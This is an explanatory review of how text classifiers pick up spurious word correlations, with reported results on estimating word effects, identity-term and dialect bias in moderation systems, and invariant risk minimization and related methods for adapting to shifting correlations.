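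Ideally, training would minimise the average squared difference between the network's weight a and the right weight α, which is a² − 2αa + α². The last term doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. By the theorem, the average of αa equals the average of a(with) − a(without). What remains is to minimise the average of

a² − 2(a(with) − a(without)),

and nobody needs to know α or the propensities to compute that.

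For a context with propensity p, the minimum is at 1/p and −1/(1 − p), the same weights as before. The two methods therefore have the same target, but training corrects different errors in each. For a network that predicts where ratings occur, mistaking a 10% chance of a rating for a 5% chance is a small error, but it produces a large error in the weight, which the Riesz objective penalises. If a word never occurs in some context, no weighting can show what effect it would have there.

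To test the estimators against a known effect, the researchers put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of comments from CivilComments. They generated new toxicity labels on which this marker had an effect of a chosen size. The marker matched another network's prediction of whether the comment was toxic in all but a small share of comments. The table shows the estimators' errors with BERT, in percentage points, when the true effect was 50 points.

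| Comments with a mismatched marker | Direct | Propensity | Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

The Riesz estimate was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in 16 of the 18 combinations of effect size, mismatch rate and network. It did worst with a smaller network, DistilBERT, at 1% mismatch, where it was off by 15.6 points on a 50-point effect. The test was also fairly easy, because the marker depended on a single yes-or-no property of the comment, while the factors that lead people to write "kill" or "8/10" are more complicated.

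### Labelling the new examples

The second half of the method trains a classifier to reproduce the estimated effect. It copies each training text with the feature switched on or off and labels the copy without human annotation.

Suppose that 90 of 100 reviews without a high rating are negative and that the estimated effect of a high rating is 0.45. Adding the rating to copies of all 100 should raise the number of positive reviews from 10 to 55, so the 10 positive reviews keep their labels and a random half of the 90 negative ones become positive. Removing the rating from reviews that have it turns some positive labels negative. Setting the effect to zero leaves every copy with its original label, so the classifier learns that the rating doesn't matter.

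The random choice is a weakness because, when the algorithm adds "8/10", a scathing review is as likely to become "positive" as a noncommittal one. A classifier trained on the copies therefore learns only how much a rating matters on average, not how to distinguish the two reviews that motivated the method. An average is even less suitable for "not", whose effects on different texts can cancel out. The target influence for "not" could then be zero, although a classifier should not ignore the word.

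### Results on comments and film reviews

Bansal and Sharma trained classifiers on two real datasets. In the first, a subsample of CivilComments, the feature was the word "kill". They discarded most of the otherwise harmless comments containing "kill", which strengthened its correlation with toxicity. In the second, IMDB, the feature was a rating of 7, 8 or 9. They replaced these ratings with a marker and deleted ratings of 2, 3 or 4.

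The group average in the table is the mean accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of feature and label, so small groups count as much as large ones. The "minority" columns show accuracy for non-toxic comments that contain "kill" and for negative reviews with a high rating.

| Training | Comments: total | Group average | Minority | Reviews: total | Group average | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
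| Ordinary | 79.38 | 65.24 | 5.80 | 88.98 | 56.25 | 5.82 |
| Estimated effect | 79.66 | 66.25 | 10.14 | 89.38 | 63.36 | 15.34 |
| Zero effect | 78.87 | 65.88 | 11.59 | 89.33 | 68.00 | 33.33 |
| Feature deleted | 78.40 | 66.02 | 15.22 | 78.71 | 76.83 | 79.37 |
| Group DRO | 73.22 | 67.11 | 44.93 | 82.25 | 73.40 | 55.56 |

On the comments, the estimated effect beat zero effect by 0.79 points in total accuracy and 0.37 points in the group average. The paper calls zero effect "substantially worse", but the 0.37-point difference is only about one standard error over three training runs. With DistilBERT, the estimated effect again beat zero effect on both measures, but an older method, product of experts, did better than either. It scored 79.94 in total accuracy and 67.63 in the group average, compared with 79.38 and 66.36 for the estimated effect.

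On the IMDB film reviews, setting the effect to zero gave a clearly better group average at almost the same total accuracy. The estimated effect may have been wrong. It was about 53 points for a high rating, but IMDB's labels are based on star ratings, which editing the text would not change. The propensity estimate was less accurate than this one in the tests with known effects, yet using it on IMDB produced a higher group average (71.21) than either version in the table.

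Deleting the rating produced the highest group average, 76.83, but lowered total accuracy by ten points. The zero-effect classifier correctly labelled 94.63% of negative reviews without a high rating but only 33.33% of those with one, compared with 81.96% and 79.37% after deletion. It clearly still relied on the rating, perhaps because each new example counted only a tenth as much as an original one in training. The experiment therefore compares two targets for the rating's influence, which the classifiers may not have reached.

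Accuracy is a poor measure of a feature's influence, as the dataset with the artificial marker shows. When the true effect was 0.5, the new label matched the marker whenever the comment's original label did, and was otherwise decided by a fair coin toss. Because the tosses are unpredictable, no classifier can have a higher expected accuracy than one that uses only the marker, which scores 87.94%. But switching the marker always reverses that classifier's prediction, so the marker's influence is 1 instead of 0.5. Training with the estimated effect gave 87.62% accuracy overall and only 4.13% and 7.75% on the two minority groups. Those groups consist entirely of comments for which the coin toss gave a label that didn't match the marker, so low accuracy on them doesn't mean that a classifier has learned the wrong effect. A better test would be to switch the marker on and off and measure how much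 the predictions change.

### "Gay", "racist" and the recorded label

Matching a feature's true effect on the label makes sense only if the labels are right. Bansal and Sharma also applied their estimator to ordinary words in CivilComments, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Word | Estimated effect on the toxic label (points) | Share of comments with the word that are toxic |
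|---|---|---|
| gay | 22.3 | 66% |
| racist | 14.6 | 75% |
| black | 12.9 | 69% |
| white | 9.9 | 67% |
| hate | 5.8 | 68% |
| guys | 0.1 | 58% |

"Gay" has a larger estimated effect than "racist", although a smaller share of the comments containing "gay" are toxic. A classifier that matched these estimates would, on average, rate a comment 22 points more likely to be toxic because it contained "gay".

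The researchers suggest that the annotators were biased, since the word "gay" should have no effect. That is plausible, but some people use "gay" as an insult, and in their comments it does contribute to the toxicity. The estimator may also have failed to remove some of the confounding, which nobody can check on real comments. The researchers expected an effect near 100 points for "racist" but estimated 14.6, which gives some reason for caution about the estimates.

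If the annotators were biased, the estimate may correctly measure the word's effect on the recorded label and still be the wrong target for a classifier. Bansal and Sharma's method lets a developer set the target to zero in that case. They leave matching a feature's effect on a corrected label for future work.

### Annotators, writers and written standards

Correcting the labels requires deciding what they should record, which the training data can't determine. Bell and Wang note that developers usually start with a loose idea of the function they want, and that infinitely many functions fit the same examples.

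Annotators' judgement is an unattractive standard for how much influence a feature should have, because it depends on who the annotators are and what they know about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two studies by Sap and colleagues that show this for dialect. In the 2019 study, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew that it was probably in African American English. In the 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs called African American English toxic more often than the others did, but were more lenient towards anti-Black language. Hiring different annotators would therefore change the "true effect" of dialect that a classifier is supposed to match.

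The writer's intent is another possible standard, and it suits reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Sabadin and colleagues contrast two test sentences, "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". Readers can tell from the rest of each sentence whether the writer is hostile. But some texts don't reveal the writer's intent. A message telling a child not to mention "our chats" to their mother could come from an older sibling planning a surprise or from an adult stranger, and no feature of the text can determine which label is correct.

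Intent may also be the wrong thing to measure. The Wikipedia annotators judged whether a comment was likely to drive people out of a discussion, and a well-meant comment can do that. Members of a group also don't necessarily agree about reclaimed words, as the title of *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) indicates.

A written standard at least makes the decision public. OpenAI's hate-speech policy, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it, prohibits content that targets people's identity or protected attributes but permits positive references to a protected group. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, also labels a sentence hateful only if it targets a protected group. By that standard, "You are human garbage" is abusive but not hateful. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models on HateCheck and found 26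 sentences that all four got wrong. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or something unprotected. The models seem to apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's, and someone who prefers that definition would not count these 24 as errors.

Different products also follow different standards. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between three guard models, which screen text for harmful content. It used Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama-Guard reached 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. Llama-Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models are meant to detect.

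The standard also determines what "zero influence" means for an identity word. Under HateCheck's definition, replacing "women" with "Mondays" in a hateful sentence changes the correct label, because hate speech must mention a protected group and Mondays are not one. Replacing "women" with "Muslims" should not change the label, so a fair hate-speech classifier's response can depend on whether a protected group is mentioned, but not on which one.

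### Identity words in recent classifiers

Commercial services were still far from this in 2024. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. In one experiment, they replaced neutral words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group. The hate-speech score averaged 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its replacement, compared with 0.05 higher for the broader LGBTQ+ label. With that average increase for "gay", a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.30 would score 0.54, and a site that deletes everything above 0.5 would remove it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five.

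The same services missed much of the hate speech that contained no obvious cue. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written statements with implicit prejudice, Jigsaw's Perspective API missed 75.4% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too much on identity words, so they flag harmless text that contains these words and miss hate speech that doesn't.

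Some newer systems make the opposite mistake with identity words. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested models on 421 HateCheck templates that differ only in which of seven groups they mention. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, showed less of the familiar bias than its overall error rates suggested. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of its 13 false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences identical except for the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, only just distinguishable from zero.

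The clearer disparity was in hateful sentences about women, which Hy4 Preview missed 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points when the instructions included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for hateful sentences about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when it was added.

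In these sentences, the word "women" lowers the chance of a correct hate-speech label, so removing the difference between groups would make the classifier fairer and more accurate. The evidence covers only short template sentences and four models, all from Chinese providers, so the result may not hold for other systems or for ordinary posts.

Some classifiers still flag harmless text that mentions queer identity or uses queer slang. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which the writer says that coming out to their parents was both very hard and very freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang. A filter used to clean training data for language models flagged 7.81% of them, and HateBERT flagged 31.16%. The flagged examples included drag slang such as "throw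 shade", so the errors are not limited to identity words and slurs.

### Dialect

A dialect affects grammar and spelling throughout a text, so changing one word can't add or remove it. The closest equivalent to a one-word change is to write the same message in two dialects. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit that did this with several language models. The models rated sentences as less professional and more toxic in African American English than in standard American English.

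Two other studies found similar results. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave texts in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These ratios may partly reflect differences in what the texts say, as well as in their dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used paired texts to study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on African American Language, and they often gave the mainstream English version a higher score.

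Dialect can be legitimate context for a toxicity score. In the 2019 study, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to call it offensive, presumably because they realised that some of its words were ordinary or friendly in that dialect. A classifier that ignored dialect could not make that correction. It makes more sense to require equal error rates across dialects, measured separately for harmless and abusive texts, than to require that dialect have no influence.

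### Zero influence and its cost

The argument for giving an identity word zero influence is that using its correlation with toxicity can harm the people it describes. If a classifier treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity because gay people are frequent targets of abuse, it will also remove more of their harmless comments. They would then suffer both the abuse and the loss of their own comments because of other people's behaviour, even if the correlation made the classifier more accurate overall.

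This argument is weaker where the identity word changes the meaning of a sentence. A remark about money or crime can invoke a stereotype when it is about one group but not when it is about another. Experiments that swap identity words mostly leave such cases out. Hartmann and colleagues chose largely short and explicit sentences because their test depends on the word not interacting with its context. Their results therefore support giving the word zero influence in simple statements, but provide little evidence about stereotypes.

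Giving a feature zero influence seems to reduce total accuracy only slightly. In the CivilComments experiment, choosing zero effect over the estimated effect lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, although the word was "kill" and not an identity word. Khani and Liang's experiment is more relevant because it hid identity terms. This lowered average accuracy by only about one point, but the classifier missed many more attacks that mentioned "gay". Hiding a word completely is a crude way to achieve zero influence, because the classifier then has no way to identify whom a comment is about.

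Prejudiced labels can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by giving a feature no influence. Suppose that annotators wrongly marked 30 of 1,000 harmless comments as toxic because they mentioned gay people. A classifier that called all 1,000 harmless would be right every time, but its measured accuracy would be 97%. One that had learned the annotators' prejudice could score 100%. Measuring the real loss would require relabeling the disputed comments by the standard the classifier is meant to apply.

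## Correlations that change from one setting to another

A developer with labelled texts from several sources can check whether a word predicts the label equally well in all of them, without estimating how much the word affects the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature *stable* if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every setting, and *unstable* if it varies. A setting can be a website, a type of product, a year, or anything else that divides texts into groups. In Eisenstein's restaurant grammar, "pizza" is unstable when 75% of pizza reviews are favourable in one town and 25% in another.

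### Stable features and causal features

A feature can be stable without having any effect on the label. Machlanski and colleagues give the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms. The symptoms don't cause the illness, but their link with it may hold from one hospital to the next. Similarly, the words of a review can have a stable link with a star rating that the reviewer chose before writing.

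Features that do affect the outcome can be unstable. Nastl and Hardt cite research on school classes, in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. "Unpredictable" is a similar case in text, since it is praise for a thriller and a complaint about brakes. All four combinations are possible:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the correct label** | "dreadful" in reviews of almost anything | "unpredictable" in reviews of different products |
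| **Does not affect it** | An identity word, if the group attracts abuse on every forum | "Spielberg", once he makes a bad film |

The identity word is a reminder that stability alone doesn't make a feature fit to use.

Stability also depends on how common each label is. Suppose that "refund" appears in 40% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. On a site where half of the reviews are negative, 89% of those containing "refund" are negative. On a site where only a tenth are negative, the share is 47%, although customers use the word the same way on both sites. By the definition above, "refund" is unstable. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out that in such cases, looking for one predictor that is best everywhere conflicts with Bayes' rule.

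No one can observe every setting. A correlation that held on five websites may fail on a sixth, so in practice a "stable" correlation is one that has held in the settings people have checked.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is a training method from 2019 designed to keep stable features and discard unstable ones. Ordinary training pools the texts from all settings and minimises the average error. IRM keeps the settings separate and searches for a representation on which the same classifier works best in every setting.

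Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so the usual version minimises the following sum over the training settings e:

Σ [R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here f gives the classifier's scores, R_e is its error in setting e, and w is a number that multiplies all the scores. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that setting. The number λ is the weight of the penalty.

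Suppose a classifier has a single cue, which points to the correct label in 70% of the texts from one site and 90% of those from another. If the sites are equally large, the cue is right 80% of the time, and ordinary training gives it a score of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The best score is lower for the first site (0.85) and higher for the second (2.20). At 1.39, the derivatives for the two sites are about 0.139 and −0.139, and their squares add up to 0.038. With λ = 100 the penalty is 3.8, while ignoring the cue would raise the summed logarithmic loss by only 0.39. IRM therefore gives the cue a score close to zero. A cue that is right 75% of the time on both sites has the same best score on both, 1.10, and incurs no penalty at that score.

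The IRM calculation does not refer to causes. IRM can detect a shortcut only if its strength differs between the training settings. If two groups of crowd workers overuse "not" in contradictions to the same degree, the word looks like a stable predictor, and a model trained with IRM will keep relying on it.

### Planted shortcuts in reviews, news and film plots

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and distinguishing thriller plots from romance plots. For each task, they created shortcuts in three ways.

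- **Generated by the label.** They gave each label an unrelated word, such as "moon" or "sun", and inserted it before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training setting and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined which word they inserted. The word matched the hidden variable 99% of the time in one setting and 90% in the other.
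- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts in which an existing property fitted the label 70% or 90% of the time. Helpful book reviews were mostly favourable, for example, and romances mostly had long plot descriptions.

They then reversed each shortcut completely in the test data. The classifier was DistilBERT, and both methods trained only its last layer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ordinary training first and IRM second.

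| Shortcut | Task | Familiar data | Reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 81.4, 75.8 | 11.7, 67.2 |
| Label | News | 81.0, 76.9 | 41.7, 79.8 |
| Label | Film plots | 81.2, 79.0 | 14.7, 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9, 83.3 | 50.1, 63.8 |
| Confounding | News | 86.2, 74.5 | 24.4, 69.9 |
| Confounding | Film plots | 74.0, 71.8 | 62.2, 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3, 78.8 | 54.4, 72.1 |
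| Selection | News | 92.6, 88.1 | 75.6, 83.6 |
| Selection | Film plots | 79.4, 71.6 | 20.9, 70.1 |

IRM did better by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine tests where the shortcut was reversed. On familiar data it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut was still useful there.

The shortcuts are very artificial. An inserted word turns "the end of the story" into "moon the end moon of moon the story", which no reviewer would write. The selection tests use properties of real texts, but the complete reversal is still extreme because the film test contains only short romances and long thrillers.

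For the label-generated shortcuts, the researchers also made 20% of the training labels wrong to stop the real content from dominating. On the news task, the better method depended on the share of wrong labels. With none, ordinary training scored 80.7% on the reversed test and IRM scored 73.3%. With a quarter of the labels wrong, ordinary training fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. On book reviews, IRM scored far higher in both cases.

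Two problems with the procedure make the results look better than a developer could expect. The researchers chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which a developer doesn't have before the change happens. This comparison also conflicts with the main results for confounding. Ordinary training beat IRM in all 12 of the comparison's combinations of task and label noise, although the researchers write that IRM always won. On news with 20% of labels wrong, ordinary training scored 81.4% in the comparison but 24.4% in the main results. The researchers don't explain the difference, so the three confounding rows are less trustworthy than the other six.

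### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. In one, a classifier had to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using short biographies. In the two training settings, 99% and 80% of the people had the usual gender for their profession, and in the test none did. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM.

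The gain was larger for professions with similar vocabulary, where gender is a relatively easy clue. It averaged 43.9 points for the five most similar pairs and 26.9 for the five least similar, such as rappers and nurses. But IRM did not always succeed. It raised accuracy on attorneys and paralegals from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than random guessing.

The other experiment resembles the Spielberg case. The researchers replaced actors' names in 5% of film reviews, mostly putting Morgan Freeman in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler in unfavourable ones. The name matched the review's sentiment 100% of the time in one training setting and 85% of the time in the other.

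| Test review | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| With a name that fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| With a name that contradicts it | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy on the original reviews by about four points. Putting Freeman in an unfavourable review still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler in a favourable one raised it by 5.1 points, so the penalty had undercorrected for Freeman and overcorrected for Sandler. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training (74.5% against 73.9%), but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 under ordinary training.

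### Settings that nobody constructed

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was and built training settings that differed in its strength. Grunenwald and colleagues report that tests with naturally occurring settings have gone less well. On WILDS, a 2021 benchmark that includes text tasks, IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In another 2021 study, IRM helped little when the settings were the genres of MultiNLI, but it did better when the researchers built settings with different amounts of a known bias.

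One explanation, from Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, is that the guarantees behind such methods assume many varied training settings, or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few settings, nobody can verify that the differences between them resemble those in future settings. The penalties may also remove information that the classifier needs. Vuong and colleagues note that combining several trained networks has improved on ordinary training more reliably than these methods have, and argue that this is because it preserves more of that information.

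Nastl and Hardt also used natural settings, but their data were tables about people, not texts. They compared sets of features, and they tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training settings. None of these methods improved on a standard model trained on every feature that plausibly influenced the outcome. Models trained on all the available features did at least as well as that standard model.

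Five tasks had features that result from the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the prediction of diabetes. On their own, these features were no better than a constant guess on familiar data, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new settings. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks. Testing a feature alone is therefore a poor way to decide whether a classifier should use it.

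The comparison is somewhat unfair to causal features, because there were often few of them. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt were confident enough to call only 5 of 7,491 features causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to such features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. But when sets of features were chosen at random, hardly any did better than the full set. The exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill that the question tested, so the only feature worth removing was one that almost certainly affects the answer.

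In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden confounders that differ between settings. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every setting, but a hidden variable made it appear to fall when the settings were pooled. IRM and ordinary training both learned the wrong direction. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden variable helped, whether or not the added feature affected the outcome.

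The same thing can happen in a mixed collection of product reviews, where the type of product is the hidden variable. The word "chapter" is neutral, but it indicates that the product is a book, so "unpredictable" is probably a compliment. A developer who deleted every word that has no effect of its own on a review's sentiment would lose this information.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason to use all the features. If settings differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor that uses all the features is the same in every setting. This condition is more plausible for comments than for health surveys, which omit more of what determines the outcome. Finding that predictor still requires enough training data to learn how rare combinations relate to the outcome, and classifiers that rely on shortcuts get those combinations wrong.

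### Learning how to use an unstable feature

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) discards any information an unstable feature could provide in the new setting. A cue that was right nine times in ten and is now wrong nine times in ten is just as informative as before, provided that the classifier learns that the correlation has reversed.

In a hypothetical version of Eisenstein's grammar, half of the restaurant reviews are positive and one in five has a negated verb. "Delicious" appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, including those that say "wasn't delicious". A classifier that uses only the adjective should therefore give a review with "delicious" a 0.80 probability of being positive. In this example, these frequencies are the same in every town, so "delicious" is a stable feature.

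The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews differs between the two towns. In the first, the word appears in 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones, a *likelihood ratio* of 3. If the odds that a review is positive are 4 to 1 before counting this word, they rise to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. In the second town the ratio is 1/3, so the odds fall to 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57.

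| Treatment of "pizza" | Prediction in the first town | Prediction in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old ratio | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ignore the word | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Use each town's own ratio | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Using the old ratio in the second town is worse than ignoring the word, but ignoring it is a mistake in both towns. The new ratio is hard to find without labelled reviews from the second town.

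Eastwood and colleagues prove that this is possible under three conditions. The feature assumed to be stable must be stable, it must be informative about the label in the new setting, and the two features must be independent given the label. The last condition holds for "delicious" and "pizza" because, once the sentiment is fixed, the grammar generates the adjective independently of the dish.

Their procedure uses the stable classifier as a stand-in for a human annotator:

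1. Apply the stable classifier to the unlabelled texts and treat its probabilities as provisional labels.
2. Use the same probabilities to estimate how common each label is and how accurate the provisional labels are.
3. Train another classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
4. Correct its predictions for the errors in the provisional labels.
5. Add the log-odds from the two classifiers and subtract the log-odds of the label in general, so as not to count them twice.

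In the second town, 25 of every 100 pizza reviews are positive, but the procedure isn't given this figure. Of every 100 reviews, 35 contain "delicious" (20 positive and 15 negative) and the other 65 contain "disappointing". The average provisional label is therefore 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.41.

This is too close to one half, because the provisional labels are often wrong. If ε₁ is the average provisional label among truly positive reviews, and ε₀ is the corresponding accuracy among negative ones, both are 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The correction is

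P(positive | pizza) = (0.41 + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.09/0.36 = 0.25,

which is exactly right. Odds of 1 to 3 for "pizza", combined with 4 to 1 for "delicious", give 0.57. Without the correction the answer would have been about 0.74.

The result holds even when the provisional labels are barely better than chance. A weak stable classifier makes the denominator small, which magnifies random error, but enough unlabelled text offsets this. The new classifier can therefore become more accurate than the one that supplied its labels.

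For realistic data, Eastwood and colleagues train a network to separate stable from unstable features. They use IRM's penalty to find the stable features and a second penalty to make the two independent given the label. All their experiments used artificial data or images. In the simplest, a stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while an unstable one was correct 95% or 70% of the time in training but 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test, IRM 74.9% and their method 89.2%. The best possible score was 90%.

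The gains on realistic images were smaller. When the four settings were photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adapting to the new setting raised a network's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points. On medical images, all the methods performed about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly.

### Words that depend on each other

Independence given the label is a strong assumption for words, because people choose words that go together. It can fail badly with negation. In the restaurant grammar, "wasn't" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The procedure learns this ratio correctly, so adding "wasn't" leaves the odds for "delicious" at 4 to 1. It therefore gives "wasn't delicious" a 0.80 probability of being positive, although every such review is negative. Among positive reviews, "wasn't" always occurs with "disappointing" and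 never with "delicious", so the words are not independent given the label.

More unlabelled text would not help. Eastwood and colleagues prove this with two features, A and B, each of which occurs in half of all texts, independently of the other. The label could be 1 only when a text has both features, or only when it has A but not B. In either case, half of the texts with A have the label 1, and none of those without A do. The unlabelled texts are also the same in both cases, so the procedure cannot determine whether B makes the label 1 more or less likely.

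A cue can also occur with a stable word for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose the stable classifier treats "great" as praise, and a site receives hundreds of reviews of *The Great Gatsby*. "Gatsby" nearly always appears near "great", even in negative reviews. The procedure would therefore treat "Gatsby" as a sign of approval and count the "great" in the title twice, once directly and once through "Gatsby".

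Redundant features cause a milder version of this error. A reviewer who writes "8/10" and then "four stars out of five" is expressing the same opinion twice. If the first score gives odds of 4 to 1 and the second gives 3 to 1, multiplying them gives 12 to 1. But the second score may add no information, in which case the right odds may still be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

A network could satisfy the condition by representing "wasn't delicious" as a single stable feature and the dish as an unstable one. On one artificial dataset that violated the condition, the method still scored 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM, though Eastwood and colleagues suspect that the violation was mild in the test setting. They consider the stable classifier perhaps the greatest practical challenge, because its probabilities have to be accurate as well as stable. If it assigns a 0.80 probability of being positive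 to reviews that are positive only 60% of the time, both the correction and the final odds will be wrong.

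## Whether the subtle cues larger models use are defects

Schwartz and Stanovsky make two seemingly conflicting arguments about faint correlations. The first is that stronger models keep solving datasets that researchers have cleaned of spurious features, because they find fainter correlations that the cleaning missed. They cite research from 2021 in which larger models did this more often. The second is that readers also rely on faint correlations, because texts leave so much unsaid. If both are right, the correlations a larger model picks up include both accidents of the data and knowledge that any competent reader uses.

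### Filtered datasets and the models that solved them

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built several well-known datasets by discarding examples that were easy for an existing model. The table shows an early score and a larger model's later score on six of them.

| Dataset | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose what happens next | 59 | 86 |
| HellaSWAG | Choose what happens next | 47 | 93 |
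| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a news text | 47 | 94 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | Choose the likelier explanation | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 79 | 90 |

Larger models solve each dataset within a year or two, often scoring higher than people do, and researchers then filter the next one more aggressively, a cycle Schwartz and Stanovsky call an arms race.

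The scores alone can't show that the models improved by finding subtler shortcuts, since a model that had learned to read better would also have improved. Filtering removes the correlations that one particular model can detect, leaving a mixture of fainter correlations and real difficulty. It also matters whether a model's predictions follow a faint correlation over what a text plainly states, because a model could be very good at detecting such correlations and still use them only when it has no better evidence.

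### Default assumptions

The case for keeping some of these correlations starts from an estimate that texts state only 12% of the information they convey, and readers supply the rest. Schwartz and Stanovsky's main example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer is Donald Trump if the question is about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. Without any context, a reader in 2022 would have assumed the question was about the present and answered Joe Biden.

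Common sense similarly relies on generalizations that have exceptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although some gifts are unwelcome. Elephants are taller than zebras, although one can imagine an elephant shorter than a zebra. A fully balanced dataset would contain as many people who were unhappy with a gift as people who were happy with one, so a model trained on it would not learn that happiness is the more likely reaction.

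Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the objection that balancing could remove "Biden is president" but keep "Biden is president in 2022". They answer that writers often don't mention the year. They also admit that defaults mislead people, who often think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest commercial city is usually its capital. Defaults also go out of date. "Joe Biden" was the right answer to "Who is the US president?" in 2022 but is the wrong one in 2026.

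They want models to learn the defaults, but where context is missing they would rather a model abstained or asked the user than guessed. Their example is the review "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought," which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. RoBERTa-large, trained on film-review sentences, labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for finding influential words each put "great" or "surprise" in the top three. They acknowledge that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is. They think a fixed set of labels encourages it, because a model that has to answer loses nothing by guessing.

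The two recommendations are compatible if the default determines how confident the model is and the harm of a mistake determines whether it answers. Suppose a cue makes the positive label 70% likely, so a guess is wrong 30% of the time. If a mistake is as bad as asking the user ten questions, guessing is on average as bad as asking three, so asking one question is better. If a mistake is only as bad as asking two questions, guessing is on average as bad as asking 0.6 of a question, so guessing is better. The model needs the 70% figure in both cases, and it can't learn that figure from data balanced to remove the correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open how a model could recognise when an educated guess is reasonable.

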